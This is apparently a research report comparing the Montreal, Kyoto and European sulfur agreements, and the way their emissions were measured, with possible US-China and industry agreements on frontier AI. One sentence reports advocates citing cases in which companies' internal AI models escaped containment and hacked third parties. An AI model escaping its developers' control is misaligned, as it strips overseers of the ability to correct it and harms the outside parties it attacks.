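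Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer deaths, which the EPA projected as far ahead as 2165. Sunstein allows that such numbers are open to question and that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But the estimated benefit of acting alone was 65 times the cost, so even if the EPA had overstated it tenfold, the benefit would still have been more than six times the cost. The Reagan administration's budget office opposed strict controls, but it lost the argument after the President's Council of Economic Advisers also found that controls would cost far less and bring far greater benefits than officials had assumed.

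Barrett concluded in 1998 that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs on its own. But the negotiations don't fit that claim well. France, Italy and Britain wanted to wait for more evidence, and Britain was worried about Imperial Chemical Industries, its big CFC producer. American negotiators proposed a 95% cut and the Europeans a freeze, and in 1987 they settled on a 50% cut by 1998. Even if a country would gain overall from a ban, its government can be influenced by a company that would lose from it.

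Even countries that wanted a ban had another concern, which economists call leakage. If they stopped making CFCs, factories could open in countries outside the treaty and sell to everyone else. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the Montreal Protocol used trade rules to address this. Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. They also had to limit both their production and their consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The original plan included a ban on goods made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them, but experts found it unworkable and the parties dropped it.

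A country outside the treaty therefore lost customers and suppliers each time another country joined. In the example, this loss is the penalty of 2. With the same penalty, the third of the five countries would also join, because it would get 5 by joining and only 4 by staying out (6 minus the penalty). The fourth and fifth would then do the same.

Trade penalties usually hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat hard to believe. Leakage made this threat easier to believe. Members wanted to keep out CFCs from non-members anyway, because those imports would have undone their own cuts. According to Barrett, members had never had to use the penalty as of 2008. When Russia threatened not to comply with the protocol, other members only had to hint that they would restrict trade with it.

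The protocol also had a minimum participation rule, under which it could take effect only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986 had ratified it. Barrett and Dannenberg read this as a way of getting past the tipping point, after which joining benefits everyone still outside. They cite work by Wagner that found that early ratifications led other countries to ratify, as expected.

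None of this made the treaty attractive to poor countries, which used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The original text let them increase their CFC use for ten years, up to a limit, before making cuts. In 1990 the parties added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that the fund helped bring in China, and that India had worried about depending on rich countries for technology. Contributions started at $240 million and had reached $5 billion by November 2023.

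Barrett's 2000 article argues that this money made the trade threat fairer, since it would have been hard to defend punishing a poor country for declining to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. The article also argues that the money shifted the free-riding problem to the rich countries, each of which now had a reason to let the others pay into the fund.

Joining a treaty has not guaranteed compliance either. In 2018 scientists reported rising emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned worldwide since 2010. According to the Stimson Center, a British environmental group traced the emissions to illegal production in China, and the Chinese government then took action.

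### What Kyoto lacked

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first treaty to set limits on greenhouse gases. Its negotiators knew the ozone treaty well, and some delegates had suggested using it as a model. Barrett's 2008 article compares the two treaties.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | Later deadlines, same final limits | No limits |
| How long limits last | Permanently | Five years (2008–2012) |
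| Help for poor countries | A fund that covers their costs | Credits for individual projects |
| Trade with outsiders | Ban on CFCs and products containing them | No restriction |
| Members that miss their targets | Implied threat of trade restrictions | Larger cuts in the next period |

Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was close to worthless. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the following period. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could hold out for one generous enough to cancel the penalty. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30% above that target.

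Kyoto did have a minimum participation rule, but it had no penalty for staying out, so holdouts could use the rule to bargain. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan demanded generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests in exchange for ratifying. They got the credit and stayed in the treaty, but the concession made it weaker.

The countries' underlying interests were different. Prominent forecasts at the time showed the worst climate damage outside the United States, and some showed a net gain for American farming. The cuts would have cost the United States more than any other country. In 1997, the Senate voted unanimously against any agreement that would hurt the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments for the same period. Sunstein notes that even the Montreal Protocol would not have met the requirement on developing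 countries.

The United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while the Europeans did roughly the reverse. This is Sunstein's best evidence that perceived national interest explains governments' positions better than general concern for the environment does. In a published reply, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison plays down large differences between the two problems and that governments also act for reasons other than costs and benefits. The ozone case can't show which explanation is right, because many conditions favored agreement at once. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger was easy to explain and that scientists largely agreed on its causes.

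The trade ban would have been hard to copy into Kyoto. CFCs were in a limited range of products, but making almost anything emits carbon dioxide, and producing two identical goods in the same country can cause very different emissions. Broad tariffs would also invite retaliation, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, penalties are less likely to produce cooperation when outsiders can retaliate. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which groups could make free trade conditional on contributing to a common good. Groups tried this less often when it needed enough votes to reach the tipping point than when any one player could impose it, but when they did try it, they got everyone to cooperate more often, and they ended up better off overall.

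### Would countries have done the same without treaties?

Many economists think environmental treaties mostly write down what governments were going to do anyway. Aakvik and Tjøtta quote Arce and colleagues as saying that such treaties "tend to codify Nash behaviour", in which each country does what suits it best given what the others are doing. The EPA's figures fit this view, at least for the United States. So does a 30% sulfur target that members would nearly have met without a treaty.

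*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason 2002) tested this on CFCs and came to the opposite conclusion. It used data from about 30 countries between 1976 and 1988, before the Montreal Protocol was in force, to estimate how CFC production changed as countries grew richer. Production rose with income up to about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, then fell. Extending that pattern forward, the paper projected that world production would have tripled over the next fifty years without the protocol.

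The projection assumes that governments would have gone on behaving as they did before 1988. That is doubtful for rich countries, because scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985 and chemical companies were making progress on substitutes by 1986. Some of these governments would surely have tightened their rules without a treaty, and the American figures suggest that at least one had strong reason to. The projection is more believable for countries with incomes well below $16,000 a head, where production was still rising with income and other needs were more urgent. Swanson and Mason found that these countries bore the greatest costs of the protocol. The Multilateral Fund paid them, and they were the most likely places for CFC factories to move to if only rich countries had banned CFCs.

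## Do governments and companies have the same reasons to cooperate on AI?

Governments and companies have only some of the same reasons to cooperate on AI as they had on acid rain. A global AI catastrophe would hurt the country and the company that caused it, so they have a stronger reason for restraint than Britain had when much of its sulfur fell on Norway. But whoever holds back on AI may lose a commercial or military lead to a rival, which a country fitting scrubbers had little reason to worry about. Governments and developers also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

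### The two-country example with a prize

Suppose two countries develop frontier AI, and each can hold back by delaying its riskiest work, at a cost of 4, the same as cutting pollution in the earlier example. A catastrophe would cost each country 100, wherever it began. If one country holding back lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, that is worth 5 to each country. With no rivalry, a country that holds back alone has a net gain of 1, so both hold back without a treaty.

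Now suppose that a country that races while the other holds back gains 3 from taking the lead, and the other loses 3. A country that holds back alone now ends up 2 worse off than if it had also raced. If its rival holds back, it gets 8 by racing and only 6 by holding back. Both countries therefore race and end up with 0, when they could have had 6 each by holding back.

In the table, "points" means how far each country thinks one country's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe.

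| | 5 points, no prize | 5 points, prize 3 | 9 points, prize 3 | A thinks 9 points, B thinks 1, prize 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 14 each | A 14, B −2 |
| Only A holds back | A 1, B 5 | A −2, B 8 | A 2, B 12 | A 2, B 4 |
| Only B holds back | A 5, B 1 | A 8, B −2 | A 12, B 2 | A 12, B −6 |
| Neither holds back | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

In general, a country holds back whatever its rival does if

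*b* > *c* + *p*

where *b* is what its own restraint is worth to it, *c* is the cost and *p* is the prize. Here *b* has to be above 7. At 9, fear of catastrophe outweighs the prize and nobody needs a treaty. Between 2 and 7, both countries would be better off if both held back, but neither will do it alone. Below 2, they would rather both race.

A treaty could help in the middle range, because two countries can keep an agreement if each knows that cheating would lead the other to stop complying. But this works only if retaliation comes soon enough. A country that cheated on sulfur for a year saved a year's costs, and its neighbor could retaliate the next year. If a year of secret AI development produces a permanent lead, retaliating afterwards achieves little.

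Disagreement causes a different problem. In the last column, A holds back alone and B races past it. Better enforcement would not persuade B to sign, because B thinks it would be worse off under a treaty both sides kept than in a race. A could pay B, though. B's restraint is worth 12 to A and costs B 6, so any payment between those amounts would benefit both. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund made similar payments to poor countries, but few governments would find it easy to pay a military rival to slow down.

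Some of the people most worried about AI think nobody would benefit from winning a race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls such a race "lose-lose" and the incentive to cheat on an agreement illusory. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If nobody can control such a system, there is no benefit in getting it first, but a government that expects to control it will see a large one.

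### Shared danger and small numbers

Developers' estimates of the danger are high. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10–25%. They also cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

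These figures don't show that a developer would gain by stopping, because in the example that depends on how much its own restraint lowers the risk. Someone can believe that catastrophe is 25% likely and still think that pausing one company would lower the chance by only 1 percentage point, because the others would carry on.

Cooperation is easier because few countries work at the frontier of AI. Barrett's theory predicts small agreements, but even an agreement between only the United States and China would cover most frontier development. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

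In *America First*, the newsletter writer mtslive suggests that the United States might slow down without China, since no other country can build a frontier model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at around seven months. A lead of that size would allow a delay of a few months without giving up first place, but not the halt of perhaps decades that Scher and colleagues want.

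The United States and China could cooperate on AI in some ways without either having to slow down. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both would benefit from sharing advances in safety testing, which may come from either country. Sharing them would require each country to give up very little, but it can also reveal secrets. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews a study by Ding of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that cooperating on the more complex technologies required a high degree of trust.

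### Could chips do what the CFC trade ban did?

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by cutting them off from trade in CFCs. The closest equivalent for AI would be cutting off access to the specialized chips that developers use to train and run it. If a country in the second column lost more than 2 points by staying outside an agreement that its rival had joined, it would join too. The penalty would have to be harsher for a government that worried less about AI. If it thought its restraint was worth only 1 point, the loss would have to be more than 6 points.

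Chips suit this purpose well in several ways. Frontier development takes thousands of them, and they come from a complex industry concentrated in a few firms. Kyoto's negotiators had no such product to restrict. As with CFCs, the threat would also be believable because members would want to keep chips away from outsiders anyway. An outsider could use them to build what the members had agreed not to build.

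Scher and colleagues propose such an arrangement. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, while non-members would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a similar proposal in Hatz's review, combines domestic safety rules, a promise to share AI's benefits, and limits on supplies to countries that stay out. This is close to the Montreal Protocol's combination of national limits, a fund and a trade ban.

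This could work on a country with no chip industry. It is much less likely to work on China, which already faces the penalty without having refused any agreement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip China can buy under license is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. In November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centers abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power.

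A penalty changes a country's decision only if joining the agreement ends the penalty. If China loses 3 whether it races or holds back, racing still leaves it better off by 2. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, so the US controls seem meant to keep China behind. To work like the Montreal ban, they would have to end once China joined an agreement. The United States would then give up part of its lead, whereas members of the ozone treaty lost little by trading CFCs with a new member.

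The threat may also be getting weaker. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. Chinese commentators expect further restrictions to speed up that effort, according to Asia Times (2026). Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's result after three years with one twenty-seventh of the compute.

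### The American and Chinese positions

Both governments have strong reasons to want the lead. An essay in Lawfare argues that the race is misguided, but says its participants believe that the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and that coming second could mean annihilation if war broke out. A government that believes this sees a prize worth much more than 3.

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the first, in Beijing in May, ended with nothing signed on AI. Before the second, in Washington in September, the Center for American Progress urged the two countries to start securing more time for research on AI control, citing recent cases in which companies' internal models had escaped containment and hacked third parties.

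The September summit produced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Analysts quoted by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating, although there had been no major breakthrough.

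At the third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules on AI while Xi called for safety cooperation and human control, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent later described an understanding that neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

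These promises require little that either government would find difficult. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". The LRTAP Convention also began without emission limits, but it included a monitoring program from the start. The two governments have only a channel for incidents, and they have not defined what counts as an incident.

Xi's greater enthusiasm for safety cooperation may reflect greater concern, but it may also reflect that China is behind and so has more to gain from a slower race. Norway and Sweden had both kinds of reason to want acid rain controls, because they were sincerely concerned and were downwind of other countries' pollution.

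Britain is trying to bring in more countries. The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use in its November 30, 2026 statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to pursue it while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. To control acid rain, West Germany instead imposed strict limits at home first, which gave its industry a reason to want the same rules for competitors.

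### Companies that promise to pause

Companies face much the same problem as countries. Finke describes a race among developers who want, or claim to want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but fear that others would overtake them. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favored a slower pace but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

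In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. A company that takes the danger seriously might still do this, because by pausing alone it would lose money and fall behind its rivals, and may reduce the overall risk very little. But every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody pauses.

Critics think Anthropic is making the race worse. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. Its signers accuse the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. The critics' case is strongest if a pause by a leading developer would prompt other developers to pause or governments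 to act. Early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol did bring in other countries, but those countries lost trade by waiting, whereas a company that delayed joining a pause by Anthropic would gain customers.

### Is nuclear arms control a closer comparison?

The incentives around AI are probably closer to those of nuclear arms control than to those of acid rain. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared falling behind the other, and each also feared a war that would destroy both. Countries were not competing to emit the most sulfur. Finke places AI between the two cases because it may threaten human survival, as nuclear and biological weapons do, but restricting it would sacrifice economic benefits, as environmental rules do.

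Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, it suspected the plan would preserve American dominance. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. By this reasoning, China is unlikely to accept a limit on AI that preserves an American lead.

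Waiting until the two countries are level is also dangerous. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a race to invent something. In the model, closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous, and spending on safety could increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has clear limits. Nuclear weapons have few uses, but AI has applications across the economy, so most scholars in the review don't call the whole competition an arms race. Private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled the early nuclear programs. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Uranium also has no equivalent to a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once someone releases them, others can run the model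 without repeating the training.

Nuclear negotiators also had clear evidence of the danger, because the bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 had shown what an atomic bomb does. Experts still dispute whether AI could cause a catastrophe on that scale.

### Two proposed agreements and how countries would leave them

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable or the treaty easier to evade, and requires owners to keep any large group of chips in monitored facilities.

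Finke assumes a similar limit on compute, signed by China and the members of NATO, and focuses on how that limit should end. None of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey set criteria for declaring that it had achieved its purpose. They mostly covered what happens when a member wants to leave early.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
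| Relaxing the limits | Once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | Once the parties accept conditions drawn up by a new organization |
| Reason for leaving early | Extraordinary events that jeopardize a country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Leaver's chips | Handed over or permanently disabled | No requirement to give them up |
| Main deterrent | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action as a last resort | Damage to reputation |

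Finke includes a notice period because a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and members would need time to respond. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Scher and colleagues try to remove the incentive to leave an agreement. A country that had to surrender its chips would gain nothing by leaving, if others could find all of them. But governments may refuse to sign an agreement that is so hard to leave, and the penalties may still fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and continued its nuclear program despite sanctions.

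A five-year agreement is easier to accept because a government that changes its mind can wait for it to expire. Developers can also wait, and Finke warns that they might spend the time preparing to expand as soon as the limit ends. Kyoto's five-year limits had a similar weakness.

Both proposals allow for a gradual start. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add restrictions as political support grew. Finke borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study ozone depletion before agreeing on any cuts. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would impose the limit on the first day and leave only the conditions for lifting it to be decided later.

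## How was air pollution measured and traced to its source?

The agreements on sulfur and CFCs depended on measurement, because a country can't respond to cheating it can't detect. For sulfur, governments calculated national emissions from fuel records. They also sampled air and rain far from the chimneys and used a computer model to work out whose sulfur had fallen where. The United States went further and required instruments inside the smokestacks, accurate enough to charge a power plant for every ton.

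### Calculating emissions from fuel

A national emission inventory lists the sources of a pollutant in a country and estimates how much each emits in a year. For sulfur the estimate is simple, because all the sulfur in the fuel has to end up in the ash, in the scrubber or in the air. The sulfur dioxide that a plant emits, in tonnes, is

*E* = 2 × *F* × *s* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*)

Here *F* is the fuel burned, *s* is the share of it that is sulfur, *a* is the share of the sulfur that stays in the ash, and *r* is the share of the remainder that a scrubber captures. The 2 accounts for the oxygen, which weighs as much as the sulfur it joins.

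A plant like the big British stations burns 5 million tonnes of coal a year. If the coal is 1.5% sulfur, it contains 75,000 tonnes of sulfur. If 5% of that sulfur stays in the ash, the other 71,250 tonnes leave the furnace as 142,500 tonnes of sulfur dioxide. A scrubber that captures 90% of the gas would cut emissions to 14,250 tonnes.

Outsiders can check much of this calculation against coal sales and samples, but the scrubber is harder to check. If the operator secretly turned it off for a tenth of the year, emissions would nearly double, to about 27,000 tonnes, but the fuel records would look the same.

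The 1985 Helsinki Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution required members to report their national sulfur emissions every year and explain how they had calculated them. *Twenty-five years of continuous sulphur dioxide emission reduction in Europe* (Vestreng, Myhre and colleagues, 2007) presents a record of reported emissions from 1980 to 2004 that EMEP had validated.

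Reporting has never been complete. In 2022, 47 of the LRTAP Convention's 51 parties submitted inventories (Fagerli, Benedictow and colleagues, *Transboundary particulate matter, photo-oxidants, acidifying and eutrophying components*, 2022). In the 2018 edition of the same annual report, Fagerli, Tsyro and colleagues warned that the quality of the inventories differed significantly between countries and that figures for the eastern part of the region often came from expert estimates.

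EMEP's emissions center, CEIP (2025), compares each country's figures with its earlier reports, independent estimates and economic data. Reviewers also look for changes to old figures. Umweltbundesamt's *Technical Annual Status Report (Stage 2) for the CLRTAP Inventory Review* (2025) highlights any national total that differs by more than 10% from the one the country last submitted. These checks can catch mistakes and clumsy cheating, but a government that consistently understated its emissions from the start would be harder to catch this way.

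### How EMEP traced sulfur across borders

Sampling stations provide evidence independent of the polluter. In 2020, 33 parties sent EMEP measurements from 173 sites, most of which measured the chemistry of rain or air. Countries put these stations away from local pollution. *Norwegian monitoring* reports that all of Norway's atmospheric chemistry sites are in rural areas, where readings generally give a good estimate of pollution from far away. EMEP also tests the laboratories. In NILU's *43rd intercomparison of analytical methods* (2025), national laboratories measured samples whose expected values the organizers already had.

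The members adopted a separate protocol in Geneva in September 1984 to finance EMEP for the long term. European members must contribute each year to the international centers that collect the data and run the model, so polluting countries help pay for the calculations of where their pollution lands. This shared funding helps answer a possible objection that the model is biased because the Norwegian Meteorological Institute runs it and Norway has long complained about other countries' sulfur.

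A station can measure how much sulfur is in the rain, but the measurement doesn't show which country the sulfur came from. To estimate that, EMEP uses a model that divides Europe and its surroundings into a grid. Modellers enter the emissions from the national inventories and the year's actual weather, and the model calculates how the pollutants travel, react and fall to the ground. Then they run it again with one country's emissions 15% lower. The difference between the two runs, multiplied by 100/15, is that country's estimated contribution to the pollution everywhere else.

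For example, a 15% cut in Poland's emissions in 2020 would have reduced the sulfur falling on Norway by about 195 tonnes. Scaling that up to all of Poland's emissions gives a contribution of 1,300 tonnes. Repeating this calculation for every country produces a table with a row for each country that receives pollution and a column for each country that emits it.

Norway's row for 2020 adds up to 23,600 tonnes of sulfur. Norway itself emitted 2,500 tonnes of this. Russia contributed 2,000, Poland 1,300, the United Kingdom 1,100 and Germany 1,000, and smaller amounts from other countries came to 3,800. The rest was mostly natural sulfur from the sea or pollution from outside the modelled area. The United Kingdom's row looks very different:

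| Source of the sulfur, 2020 (tonnes) | Falling on Norway | Falling on the UK |
|---|---|---|
| The country itself | 2,500 | 22,500 |
| Other countries | 9,200 | 4,600 |
| Natural emissions from the sea | 6,400 | 5,800 |
| Outside the modelled area | 4,100 | 3,400 |
| Ships, volcanoes and nearby parts of Asia and Africa | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Total | 23,600 | 37,800 |

Each column shows where a country's emissions went. The United Kingdom emitted 68,100 tonnes of sulfur in 2020. About a third fell on the country itself, almost half fell on the North Sea and the northeast Atlantic, and 12,600 tonnes fell on other countries.

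In 1982, a newspaper put Britain's contribution to sulfur pollution in Norway at 60,000 tons a year. If that figure counted sulfur dioxide, it was equivalent to 30,000 tons of sulfur, and Britain's contribution has since fallen by about 96%. If it counted sulfur alone, the fall is larger.

The Helsinki Protocol required EMEP to calculate how much sulfur crossed national borders every year before the members met, and negotiators later used these estimates to set targets. Governments could still argue about who should pay for cuts, but they were working from the same estimates. The protocol let a country cut either its total emissions or the sulfur crossing its borders, and nobody could have checked the second kind of cut without a model.

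The entries are estimates, and some are much more reliable than others. In 2018 the modellers tried three grid sizes for five countries. Their estimates of how much of each country's own sulfur fell within its borders changed by only a few percent, but some cross-border estimates changed more, especially when the amounts were small or the sulfur had to cross mountains. The estimate that Norway received 1,300 tonnes from Poland is therefore more reliable than the estimate that it received 100 tonnes from Belgium. The model also uses the emissions that governments report, so a country that understates its emissions will seem to export less. Measurements downwind can reveal this if they are consistently higher than the model predicts and come from enough stations to rule out a fault in the model.

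### Monitors in American smokestacks

The US sulfur trading program needed emissions figures for each plant, not only a national total. EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025) gives two reasons for measuring each unit accurately: to keep the value of allowances consistent and to ensure that the promised cuts happen. A plant that undercounted its emissions would need fewer allowances than a competitor that emitted the same amount.

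Most plants use a continuous emission monitoring system. Every hour it records the concentration of sulfur dioxide in the smoke, in parts per million, and the flow of gas up the stack, in cubic feet. Plants also record nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide or oxygen, and in some cases moisture. The hourly sulfur dioxide emissions, in pounds, are

1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × concentration × flow

If a plant's stack gas contains 500 parts per million of sulfur dioxide and flows at 60 million cubic feet an hour, the plant emits 4,980 pounds of sulfur dioxide, or about 2.5 tons, every hour. At this rate, it uses about two and a half allowances an hour.

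Monitors break down, and an operator might be tempted to let one fail when the smoke is dirty. The regulations reduce that temptation by making long or frequent gaps in the data expensive. *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, in the online edition of the federal rules (eCFR), sets out which concentration a plant has to report when it has no valid reading. That concentration depends on how reliable the plant's monitor has been over the previous 8,760 hours of operation, equal to a year of running nonstop.

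The table applies the rules to a 30-hour gap at the example plant, which actually emitted 75 tons in that time. The concentrations are invented.

| Hours with valid readings | Concentration the plant must report | Example (parts per million) | Tons charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 600 | 90 |
| 90–95% | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours | 700 | 105 |
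| 80–90% | Highest of the last 720 valid hours | 800 | 120 |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce | 2,000 | 300 |

In the top two rows, the plant fills a short gap with the average of the hours just before and after it. A gap counts as short if it lasts up to 24 hours for the most reliable monitors, or up to 8 hours for those in the second row. For longer gaps, the plant has to use either that average or the value in the table, whichever is higher.

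The rule for short gaps leaves some room for cheating. An operator with a good record could switch off the monitor during a few hours of high emissions and report the average of the cleaner hours before and after. But every missing hour counts against the plant's record, and a plant with more than 438 missing hours out of 8,760 drops to the second row.

In practice, little data is missing. EPA (2021) examined about 181 million hourly values that 3,963 units reported between 2015 and 2019, and found that 99.4% were measurements. For sulfur dioxide concentration, plants had to fill in 0.9% of hours, and they used the harshest substitute values for 0.2% or less.

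Plants send the hourly data to EPA every quarter. After the end of the year, EPA adds up each plant's emissions and deducts one allowance per ton from its account. A plant with too few allowances pays a penalty. EPA also publishes the hourly data, so a competitor or an environmental group can check the totals. Publication alone may not achieve much, since transparency rules made no detectable difference across the treaties that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed, but here plants also have to give up an allowance for each ton they report.

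The system relies on a national government that can order companies to install equipment, can certify that equipment, and can punish companies for tampering with it. None of the sulfur treaties gave one country that authority over another's power stations.

### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody reported

The ozone treaty provided the best test of whether emissions can be measured without countries' cooperation. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, even though no country had reported producing more of it.

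They could detect the rise because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so measurements from a modest number of stations are enough to estimate the total. Scientists can then calculate releases from changes in that total, without relying on government reports. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and that natural processes destroy 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, someone must have released 60,000. If it falls by only 27,000 the next year, releases have grown by about 13,000 tonnes.

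A global total can't show where the gas came from, so researchers needed stations close enough to a source to catch its pollution before it mixed with the rest of the air. Two such stations are Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and Hateruma, in Japan. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, describes how they combined the readings with models that use weather data to simulate the path of a plume. Like EMEP's modellers, they connected pollution in one country to emissions in another, but they worked backwards from the measurements instead of forwards from an inventory. MIT dates the rise in emissions from eastern China to 2013.

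Results published in May 2019 showed that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Nature Asia reports that the increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and probably resulted from unreported new production and use.

The air samples could not show which factories had made the CFC-11 or how much they had made. Manufacturers had mainly used the chemical to make insulating foam, which can hold some of it for years, so emissions are a poor guide to production. Evidence about the producers had to come from people investigating locally, including the British environmental group that traced the gas to illegal production in China.

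The Conversation (2019) reported that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal plants over the previous several years. Emissions from eastern China then fell quickly. They were about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, compared with about 7,200 tonnes per year before the rise began. The timing suggests that exposure helped, but some of the closures came before the 2019 study, so the study can't have been the only cause.

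Detection was slow, however. The rise was first reported about five years after it began, and in 2014–2017 alone eastern China released roughly 28,000 tonnes more than it would have at the earlier rate. The stations also failed to locate all of the increase. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts the global rise after 2012 at 11,000 to 17,000 tonnes a year, which leaves 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes that eastern China does not explain. The Conversation noted shortcomings in the networks that detect regional emissions. If a factory had opened with no station downwind, scientists would have seen the global total change without knowing which government to ask.

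### Why sulfur was easier to measure than other pollutants

Sulfur emissions are easier to compare across countries and years than emissions of soot and other fine particles, which have no fixed definition. Some vapors turn into particles only after they leave a chimney. Fagerli and colleagues found in 2022 that some countries counted these vapors, others did not, and for some it was unclear. Two countries with identical stoves could therefore report different totals. EMEP's emissions center had to bring in 21 experts to review the figures, and it replaced the figures from countries that had probably left the vapors out.

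Much of the sulfur also came from a small number of large chimneys. Fewer than 4,000 units supplied the American data, and a government can require a monitor on each of them, which it can't do for every household that burns wood. European estimates of wood smoke remain very uncertain, so in the winter of 2017–2018 researchers measured a chemical that burning wood releases and concluded that burning wood and other plant matter produced more than 30% of the carbon in airborne particles at 34 of 42 sites. Air samples can show that an emissions inventory has missed a large amount of pollution, but they can't identify the households responsible.

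Sulfur and CFCs leave the country that emits them, so Norway could collect British sulfur and South Korea could detect Chinese CFC-11 without permission from Britain or China. But someone has to keep paying for the monitoring stations. Between 2010 and 2020, 35% of the parties improved their basic EMEP monitoring and 37% cut it back.

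## What could be measured and verified in AI development?

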